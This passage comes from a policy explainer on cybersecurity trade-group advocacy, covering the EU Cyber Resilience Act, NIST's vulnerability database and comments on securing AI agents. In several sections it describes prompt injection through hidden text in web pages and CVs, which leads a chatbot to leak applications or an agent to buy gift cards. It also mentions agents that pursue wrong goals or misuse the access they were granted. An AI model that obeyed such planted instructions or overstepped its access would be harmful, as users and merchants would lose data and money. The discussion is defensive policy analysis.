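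On 28 October 2024, five days after the date of the final Act, the Council published a guide to managing vulnerabilities under it. The guide was a resource for companies, not a request to the EU, so it can't be compared with what the EU adopted. Much of what the Act requires of companies is close to what the Council advocates. Geiger and Botting explained that makers need a policy for coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a single point of contact for reports. A maker that learns of a flaw in someone else's component must tell whoever maintains that component, which matches the Council's rule that whoever can fix a flaw should hear about it first. The Act also encourages EU countries to protect good-faith researchers from prosecution and civil liability, and makers to consider bug bounties.

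### The fight over 72 hours

The Council's next chance came with the follow-up rule, which settles when a national team may delay passing a report to other teams. A team may do so if the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit, limits on how recipients handle the report would not solve the problem, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- the maker expects to have a fix or workaround within 72 hours;
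- the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack;
- the team can share enough of the report for the others to protect people, and hold back the rest;
- the team learned of the flaw while acting as a trusted go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

A team may also withhold a report from a counterpart that cannot keep it confidential, or stop sharing reports through the platform if hackers have compromised it.

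The Council and the Coalition commented in November 2025. Their positions overlapped, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act on Delaying Dissemination* records which group made each request. The table covers the Council's points.

| What the Council said | What the Commission adopted |
|---|---|
| The 72-hour limit should be more flexible | 72 hours, with no extension |
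| Authorities should read "sufficient" information to build an attack broadly | The draft's wording, unchanged |
| It supported the condition on coordinated disclosure | The draft's wording, unchanged |
| The EU needs safeguards against governments misusing reports | No such safeguards |

The European Commission adopted the articles on delay on 11 December 2025 exactly as they appeared in its draft of 16 October. It made small changes to the introductory text. One of them emphasises that a team is never required to delay, which is not what the Council wanted.

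The Commission had little time to do anything else. It had already taken three drafts to ENISA and the national teams when it opened the public consultation on 16 October. The consultation received 34 replies and closed on 13 November, four weeks before the legal deadline of 11 December. The Commission published the rule in April 2026 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881*.

HackerOne's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Delegated Regulation on Specifying the Terms and Conditions* (2025), a separate submission from a Council member, explains why 72 hours seemed too short. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, cited research in which the median time to resolve a vulnerability was as long as 52 days. She wanted extensions to last as long as a maker was actively working on a fix. She also wanted the rules to let makers delay reports to ENISA itself, which the Act allows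 only in exceptional cases and only in part.

Many fixes do take weeks, as Cohen said, but an extension that lasts as long as the maker keeps working would have almost no limit, and the maker would be reporting on its own progress. The 72-hour limit also matters less than it appears. The router company needed two weeks, so it could not have used that condition. But if its report contained enough information to build an attack, the Irish team could have withheld the report from the French and German teams until the update came out on 20 October. The company would have no right to insist on this, since the decision belongs to the team.

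The condition on coordinated disclosure is narrower than the Center's summary suggests. It applies only when the national team acts as the go-between, but most researchers who follow the usual practice report flaws directly to the software's maker.

On 13 April 2026 the Council filed a submission on the Commission's draft guidance to the Act. The final guidance, dated 27 July, is more than 80 pages long. It is not binding, so it could not have removed the 24-hour duty. The Coalition, which had also commented in April, welcomed the guidance in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), citing clearer scope, more flexibility in supporting products and a lower risk that routine security fixes would bring heavy paperwork. These concerns are quite different from the Council's argument about telling governments.

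### What AI changes

All of these rules assume that flaws turn up at a rate people can handle. AI models now find them at a record pace, and ITPro reported in 2026 that the bottleneck is now understanding and fixing them. In late June, Apple announced plans to speed up its software patches because of AI.

When a model can find a flaw from a small hint, even a brief early report is more dangerous if it leaks to attackers. The Commission considered it rare for a report to contain enough for an unskilled person to build an attack, but capable models probably make it less rare. The Council's request for a broad reading of that condition therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2025. However, attackers with the same models can also find the flaw without a leak. A maker that takes 52 days to fix a flaw leaves its customers exposed for longer than it may realise, and withholding the report from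 governments does nothing to help them.

EU officials have begun to respond. The law firm Freshfields describes a 2026 action plan on AI and cybersecurity, followed by two ENISA papers on handling vulnerabilities. The papers cover when a company must fix a known flaw immediately and when it may reasonably wait, but they create no new legal duties.

In the United States, the strain shows most clearly in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws that NIST runs and thousands of organisations use to decide what to fix first. The Council thinks the government handles this information badly. It doesn't object to the government having it, because the database, unlike the EU's reporting platform, holds flaws that are already public.

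The Council published a paper on the database on 12 May 2024, well before the latest surge. The Council warned that "longstanding administrative and technological challenges" had led to "a serious degradation" in the service (quoted in Livesay, 2024, *Hacking Policy Council advocates for improvements to NIST vulnerability database*). It wanted NIST to modernise the database so that organisations would not lose a key source of information about risk.

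The Center did not always give the trouble at NIST's database the same weight. Its 2025 paper on the CVE Program, a separate US-funded scheme run by the nonprofit MITRE, left it out. In Energy Central's *Don't worry about the CVE Program*, a blogger criticised the paper and thought the database trouble was the biggest threat to the program.

Later events have supported the Council's warning. In April 2026 NIST cut back what it analyses for the database. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* blamed the cutback on underinvestment in a public good. A month later the Commerce Department's inspector general found significant failures in how NIST ran and governed the database, and told the agency to write a plan to fix them. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) urged NIST to use that plan to improve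 coordination between agencies, update its technology and regain the trust of security professionals.

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public for ideas. CyberScoop reported that NIST was concerned that language models were becoming better at finding and exploiting flaws at scale, and that it considered periodic scans and manual repairs increasingly inadequate. It wanted a database that could handle more flaws, with more automation and data that other systems could use easily. NIST also mentioned vulnerability disclosure programmes as part of the new design, according to disclose.io's *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026). The Council filed its comments on 13 October, the deadline.

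## What has the Center told the US government about securing AI?

The Center's groups have mainly told US agencies to build on the cybersecurity guidance that companies already follow, and to add to it only where AI is different. They have also asked for more outside testing of AI systems and more protection for the testers. Many companies and other trade groups gave similar advice, so a government document that matches the Center's advice is weak evidence that the Center influenced it.

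### How a request for comment works

Most of this advice came in reply to requests for comment, in which an agency publishes a draft or some questions and anyone may respond. In January 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that deals with AI testing and security, asked how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) had 24 questions under five headings. People had two months to answer as many as they liked through a government website, where CAISI would post relevant replies unedited. CAISI said replies "may inform" its work but did not promise to follow the advice.

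A comment takes little effort to write, and NIST's guidance can have real force even though it is voluntary. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews more than 80 of the replies to CAISI. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to build it into their own requirements. A company that already follows one NIST framework therefore has reason to want the next one to resemble it.

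Companies can present a joint position through a trade group and still file separately. Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, three of the Coalition's founders, each sent CAISI their own comments.

### The early filings

The Hacking Policy Council sent its first AI comments to NIST on 2 February 2024. NIST (2023) had asked for help with its tasks under President Biden's executive order on AI, which included writing guidelines for AI red teaming. The Council called testing a key safeguard against poor security, discrimination and inaccuracy, but wanted it to be one part of a programme that also included risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the Council also emphasised the difference between security testing and other kinds, a point it made to NIST again two years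 later.

In July 2024 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced five products under Biden's order, according to *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), filed by the Center for AI Policy, a separate advocacy group. One was draft guidance on how developers of powerful general-purpose models can stop people from deliberately using them to cause harm. NIST (2024) set a 9 September deadline for comments, and the Council filed that day. A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). A year later NIST was still citing that draft, not a final version.

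The Council's next filing, on 10 October 2024, concerned a proposal for mandatory reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* put the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers above it would have reported every quarter on their work, security measures and red-teaming results.

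The Future of Life Institute recorded that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis the Bureau had given for its rule. The next month, the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The Council replied on 15 March with comments on AI security testing and vulnerability disclosure, according to *Advocacy and Activism*. HackerOne published its own comments, and IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* counted more than 8,700 comments by 18 March. The White House issued the plan on 23 July 2025 (OSTP (2025)).

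### The Cyber AI Profile

The Center's groups have said more about the Cyber AI Profile, which NIST is still writing. A profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to a particular field. This one is designed to help organisations secure their AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026.

The Coalition had supported the idea from the start. When NIST circulated a concept paper, the Coalition replied that AI is software and that many established ways of securing software "translate easily" to it. West and Kotz wrote for the Center that AI brings new challenges but does not by itself necessarily require organisations to change their basic approach.

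The Coalition liked the draft too, and asked NIST to improve it in several ways. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law summarised the requests:

- **Existing frameworks.** NIST already has separate guidance on AI risk, secure software development, security controls and privacy. The Coalition wanted the Profile to explain how these fit together.
- **Governance.** The draft attached governance to individual controls. The Coalition wanted more on overall goals and strategy, because AI systems change quickly and may give different answers to the same input.
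- **Changes after release.** Retraining or a new use can introduce new risks, so organisations should keep monitoring and reassessing a system.
- **Agents and identity.** The Coalition found that the draft did not deal with the demands that agents place on identity systems, especially when agents deal with each other and no person is involved. It also wanted guidance on telling people and AI systems apart.

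The request about frameworks is probably the most useful to an ordinary company, which may have to decide on its own which of several overlapping NIST documents to follow. The Center has done some of this work by comparing AI frameworks from around the world with NIST's.

The Council filed its own comments on the draft, mainly asking NIST to separate security risks from trustworthiness concerns such as bias and false answers, because organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two in different ways. For example, a company that screens job applicants with a chatbot might receive a report that hidden text in a CV makes the chatbot reveal other people's applications. Its security team can reproduce the fault in minutes and keep it quiet until there is a fix. Another report might show that the chatbot ranks women slightly lower across thousands of CVs. Confirming that requires statistics,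 fixing it may require retraining, and there is less reason to keep it secret because there is no attacker to hide it from.

This request is compatible with the Council's campaign for a Section 1201 exemption for trustworthiness research, since both kinds of tester can have legal protection even if their reports go to different teams.

The Council also asked NIST to encourage vulnerability disclosure policies, AI red teaming and bug bounties that cover AI flaws, and to stress that researchers need protection. The Center's summary describes this as protection for "authorized, good-faith testing". That leaves out researchers who keep testing a company's chatbot after the company has told them to stop, who perhaps have the most to fear.

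NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance and the need for consistent AI terms among the main themes. The Coalition had raised governance and the Council had raised consistent terms, but people from government, industry and universities all contributed to the workshop. Participants also discussed how to keep the Profile stable over time, which may be hard to reconcile with the frequent updates the Coalition wants for AI guidance. As of August 2026, NIST had not yet published the next draft.

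### What the two coalitions said about AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or buying things, with little or no human supervision. It combines one or more AI models with software that gives them tools. CAISI's inquiry, which closed on 9 March 2026, was mainly about risks that come from the model. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection) or tamper with the model's training data. CAISI was also concerned that a model might pursue the wrong goal and do damage even if nobody had attacked it.

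The Coalition replied that agents are, in the Center's words, "an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm". The Coalition thought NIST already had solid standards for protecting software and AI, and should focus on what makes agents different.

The Coalition's comments went on to say that ordinary software usually works within a well-defined environment, while an agent may plan a series of actions across several systems and vendors. An organisation therefore cannot judge an agent's risk, they said, without knowing what the agent is allowed to do and which systems it can reach. The Coalition wanted organisations to log and monitor agents' actions, and to enable people to review those actions and intervene where appropriate. It considered "black box" systems unacceptable where agents make important decisions that affect the physical world.

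The Coalition also wanted tests designed for agents. A tester might try to change an agent's goal, lead it into a harmful decision over several steps, or use its access to one system to attack another. The Coalition added that tests of companies' AI systems often expose failures within minutes.

The Coalition wants people to supervise agents because agents work so fast and on such a large scale, but for the same reason people cannot check every action. The Center's summary does not resolve this problem. Some other commenters had a partial answer. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all wanted human approval to depend on the stakes, so that an agent might summarise a contract on its own but need permission to renew it for $1 million.

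The Better Identity Coalition, the Center's digital identity group, told CAISI in a separate filing to start with identity. Most of the systems websites use to block bots were not built to recognise a bot that a customer has sent. The group wanted a way to prove which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. It had earlier commented to the Treasury on AI in financial services, according to the Center's *Insights & Research*.

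### One purchase by an agent

Dana wants an agent to buy her a pair of running shoes for up to $120. The simplest method is to give it her password for an online shop that has her card on file. The agent can then do anything Dana can do there. If it follows hidden instructions on a product page to buy gift cards, the shop will see an ordinary order from Dana's account.

The Better Identity Coalition set out aims and left the design to NIST and others. A purchase that met those aims might go like this:

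1. Dana signs in to her payment app and approves one purchase of running shoes, for up to $120, before midnight.
2. The app gives the agent a digital permit with those limits. The permit carries a cryptographic signature, so the shop would notice any change to it, and it does not contain Dana's password.
3. The agent finds a pair for $105 and sends the shop its order and the permit.
4. The shop checks the signature and the limits. It now knows that the agent is working for a real customer, and it accepts the order.
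5. The app and the shop keep records of what Dana approved and what the agent ordered.

If hidden text caused this agent to order gift cards, the shop would refuse the order at step 4. If the shoes turned out to be the wrong kind, the records would help show whether Dana or the agent had made the mistake, and so who should pay. But the permit only limits the damage, because the agent could still spend $119 of Dana's money on bad shoes from a dishonest shop.

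### Are agents really nothing new?

The Coalition's view that agents are an evolution fits what most respondents told CAISI about defences. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official account of the replies, reported wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was to extend the existing frameworks. BSA (2026), a software trade group, wanted to modernise traditional defences without replacing them.

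It fits less well with what they said about threats. Riggs and colleagues also reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats are discouraging people from adopting agents, and that the old principles will need adapting. *Agent Security RFI*, a filing by the think tank CNAS, similarly says that many of the questions are old but that agents also bring "distinct and novel challenges".

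Prompt injection is a new threat, but the best defence against it, giving a program only the access it needs, is one of the oldest rules in computer security. Wallsten and Oh Lam cited filings reporting that attackers who adapt to a model's defences get past them more than 90% of the time. Several companies concluded that something outside the model must enforce limits on the agent.

A harder case for the Coalition is an agent that causes harm using access it is supposed to have, with no attacker involved. Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the government's existing definitions of a security incident do not fit this case, and adding an example to the old guidance would not be enough. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined such events separately, while still stressing traditional cybersecurity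 principles. (By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The following month, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI with a new index for attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

The Coalition sounded much less calm on 14 May 2026, two months after CAISI's deadline. It and nine other trade associations, including BSA, TechNet and the Independent Community Bankers of America, called for immediate federal action on AI and cybersecurity. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) described a "structural shift" and said that longstanding assumptions about the speed of attacks, the number of flaws people find and the integrity of the software supply chain "no longer hold". It cited tests in which AI models did in weeks what had taken a year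 of manual penetration testing.

Ari Schwartz gave an example at a panel discussion in Washington on 12 June, recorded in the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). He had spoken to three Coalition members in Project Glasswing, which gave companies early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Two years earlier, one of them needed about 50 urgent patches for flaws that attackers knew how to exploit. Mythos was now finding 40 flaws a day there, each with working exploit code. Schwartz called this a 300-fold change, which is about right if the 50 was a yearly figure. The comparison is rough because it comes from one unnamed company and compares flaws that attackers could already exploit with flaws that a defender's tool found. Still, a much smaller rise would overwhelm a team that patches by hand.

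The letter does not directly contradict the Coalition's comments to CAISI. The comments concerned protecting agents from attack and misbehaviour, and CAISI had told people not to send general views on the use of agents for cyberattacks. The letter was largely about attackers who use AI against other targets. It also asked the government to build on established guidance and fill specific gaps, much as the Coalition had asked NIST to do. Schwartz, who called the short-term outlook "unfathomably bad", joined other panellists in recommending software updates and multi-factor authentication, both well-established measures.

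But a large enough change in speed also changes what organisations have to do. A company that gets 40 serious flaws a day cannot have an engineer study each one for a week, so it must automate much of the work and decide which flaws can wait. The Coalition accepted this in its letter, asking for security operations in close to real time and a framework "specifically tailored to AI-accelerated cyber risk". These requests are hard to reconcile with its earlier view that AI need not change an organisation's basic approach. Its claim of continuity is therefore sound advice to NIST about where to start, but it understates the change security teams now face.

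The signatories' interests changed less. The comments to CAISI discouraged entirely new standards, and in the letter the signatories asked the government to reduce and simplify the rules on reporting cyber incidents and to reconsider the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule for public companies. They argued that overlapping reports take time from teams that are already struggling. They also urged agencies to buy modern AI-driven security platforms, which some Coalition members sell. Other requests had less to do with the members' sales. The signatories wanted to restore the kind of coordination on critical infrastructure that government and industry had through a council closed in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* discussed the letter in the context of that closure and job cuts at CISA.

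### Events and playbooks

The Center also tries to influence policy through events, such as its CyberNext DC conference, and through publications based on them. At RSAC 2026, a large security industry conference, it held a roundtable on how AI agents will find one another and then published the main points. Dana's agent, for instance, needs a way to find shops that accept orders from agents, and whoever runs a directory of those shops can decide which ones the agent finds.

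Companies are already competing to supply a system for identifying agents. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed to CAISI a naming system for agents based on domain names. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that any design NIST chooses will become the default for everyone else and give its inventor a lasting advantage.

The Center has also written a guide for governments, *Developing a National Cybersecurity Strategy*. It reviews nine countries' strategies, and its recommendations include assessing national risks, funding the work adequately and adapting to AI. The Center and Cisco both say that Cisco suggested the subject, paid for the guide and contributed expertise. The Center showed a first draft to companies, government cyber experts from several countries and others at a roundtable hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

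Cisco has ties to the Center and sells security products. In announcing the guide, Cisco also promoted its own work helping governments carry out their strategies. The guide's advice is fairly conventional, and the sponsorship is public, so a government can take it into account.

In 2026 the Center published a second playbook, for governments adapting their strategies to the most capable AI models. It advises them to begin with their national risks and strengthen basic defences, then choose specific uses for AI and increase spending on them.
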